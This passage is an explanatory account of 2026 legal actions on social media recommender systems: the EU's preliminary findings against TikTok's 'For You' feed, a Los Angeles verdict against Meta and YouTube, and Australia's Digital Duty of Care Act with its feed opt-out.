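Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks and lists changes to recommender systems among the possible remedies. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes three preliminary findings against TikTok this year. In February the European Commission, which enforces the law, objected to addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. In July it issued findings on the protection of minors.

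The finding of 6 November concerns the recommender most directly. The European Commission objects in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the more people interact with a type of video, the more similar videos they receive, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials called this the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

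The legal test is the risk of harm, so the law can apply to a shift that raises engagement. But the platform makes the initial assessment of whether there is such a shift. Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems itself but, in the Commission's view, had not analysed them properly. The Commission also describes a feedback loop that a myopic recommender could produce. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports that the proposed remedies would change how the algorithm prioritises videos. TikTok could perhaps do this by limiting similar videos in the final ranking, without changing the reward or horizon used in training.

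In Los Angeles, a jury held Meta and YouTube legally responsible for apps that it judged addictive and damaging to young users. Scientific American's *Do you think these social media apps are addictive?* calls it the first trial of its kind. The verdict gives companies a financial reason to avoid compulsive use, even when such use raises engagement, though it does not bind other courts or tell a company how to train a recommender. If a recommender changes people in ways that leave them content and cause no provable injury, the case would be much harder to bring before a jury.

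Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November, providing for the opt-out that the government announced in September. The announcement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), says that platforms must notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. The government has announced a 12-month transition, and the minister still has to make the rules on which services must offer the choice and how it will work, according to GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026).

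Someone who opts out will see posts from the friends and creators they follow, but GeekRadar points out that this doesn't specify how the platform orders those posts. Unless the rules forbid it, a platform could rank them with a long-horizon recommender. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred the algorithmic feed to be off until people chose it.

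The rest of the Act could affect design more. Platforms must address foreseeable risks of serious harm and assess their risks in writing every year (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). For under-18s, the duty also covers harmful design features, which could include a recommender that keeps steering a teenager towards material on eating disorders. A court can impose a penalty of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Act may not last, because the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to work for its repeal if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026).
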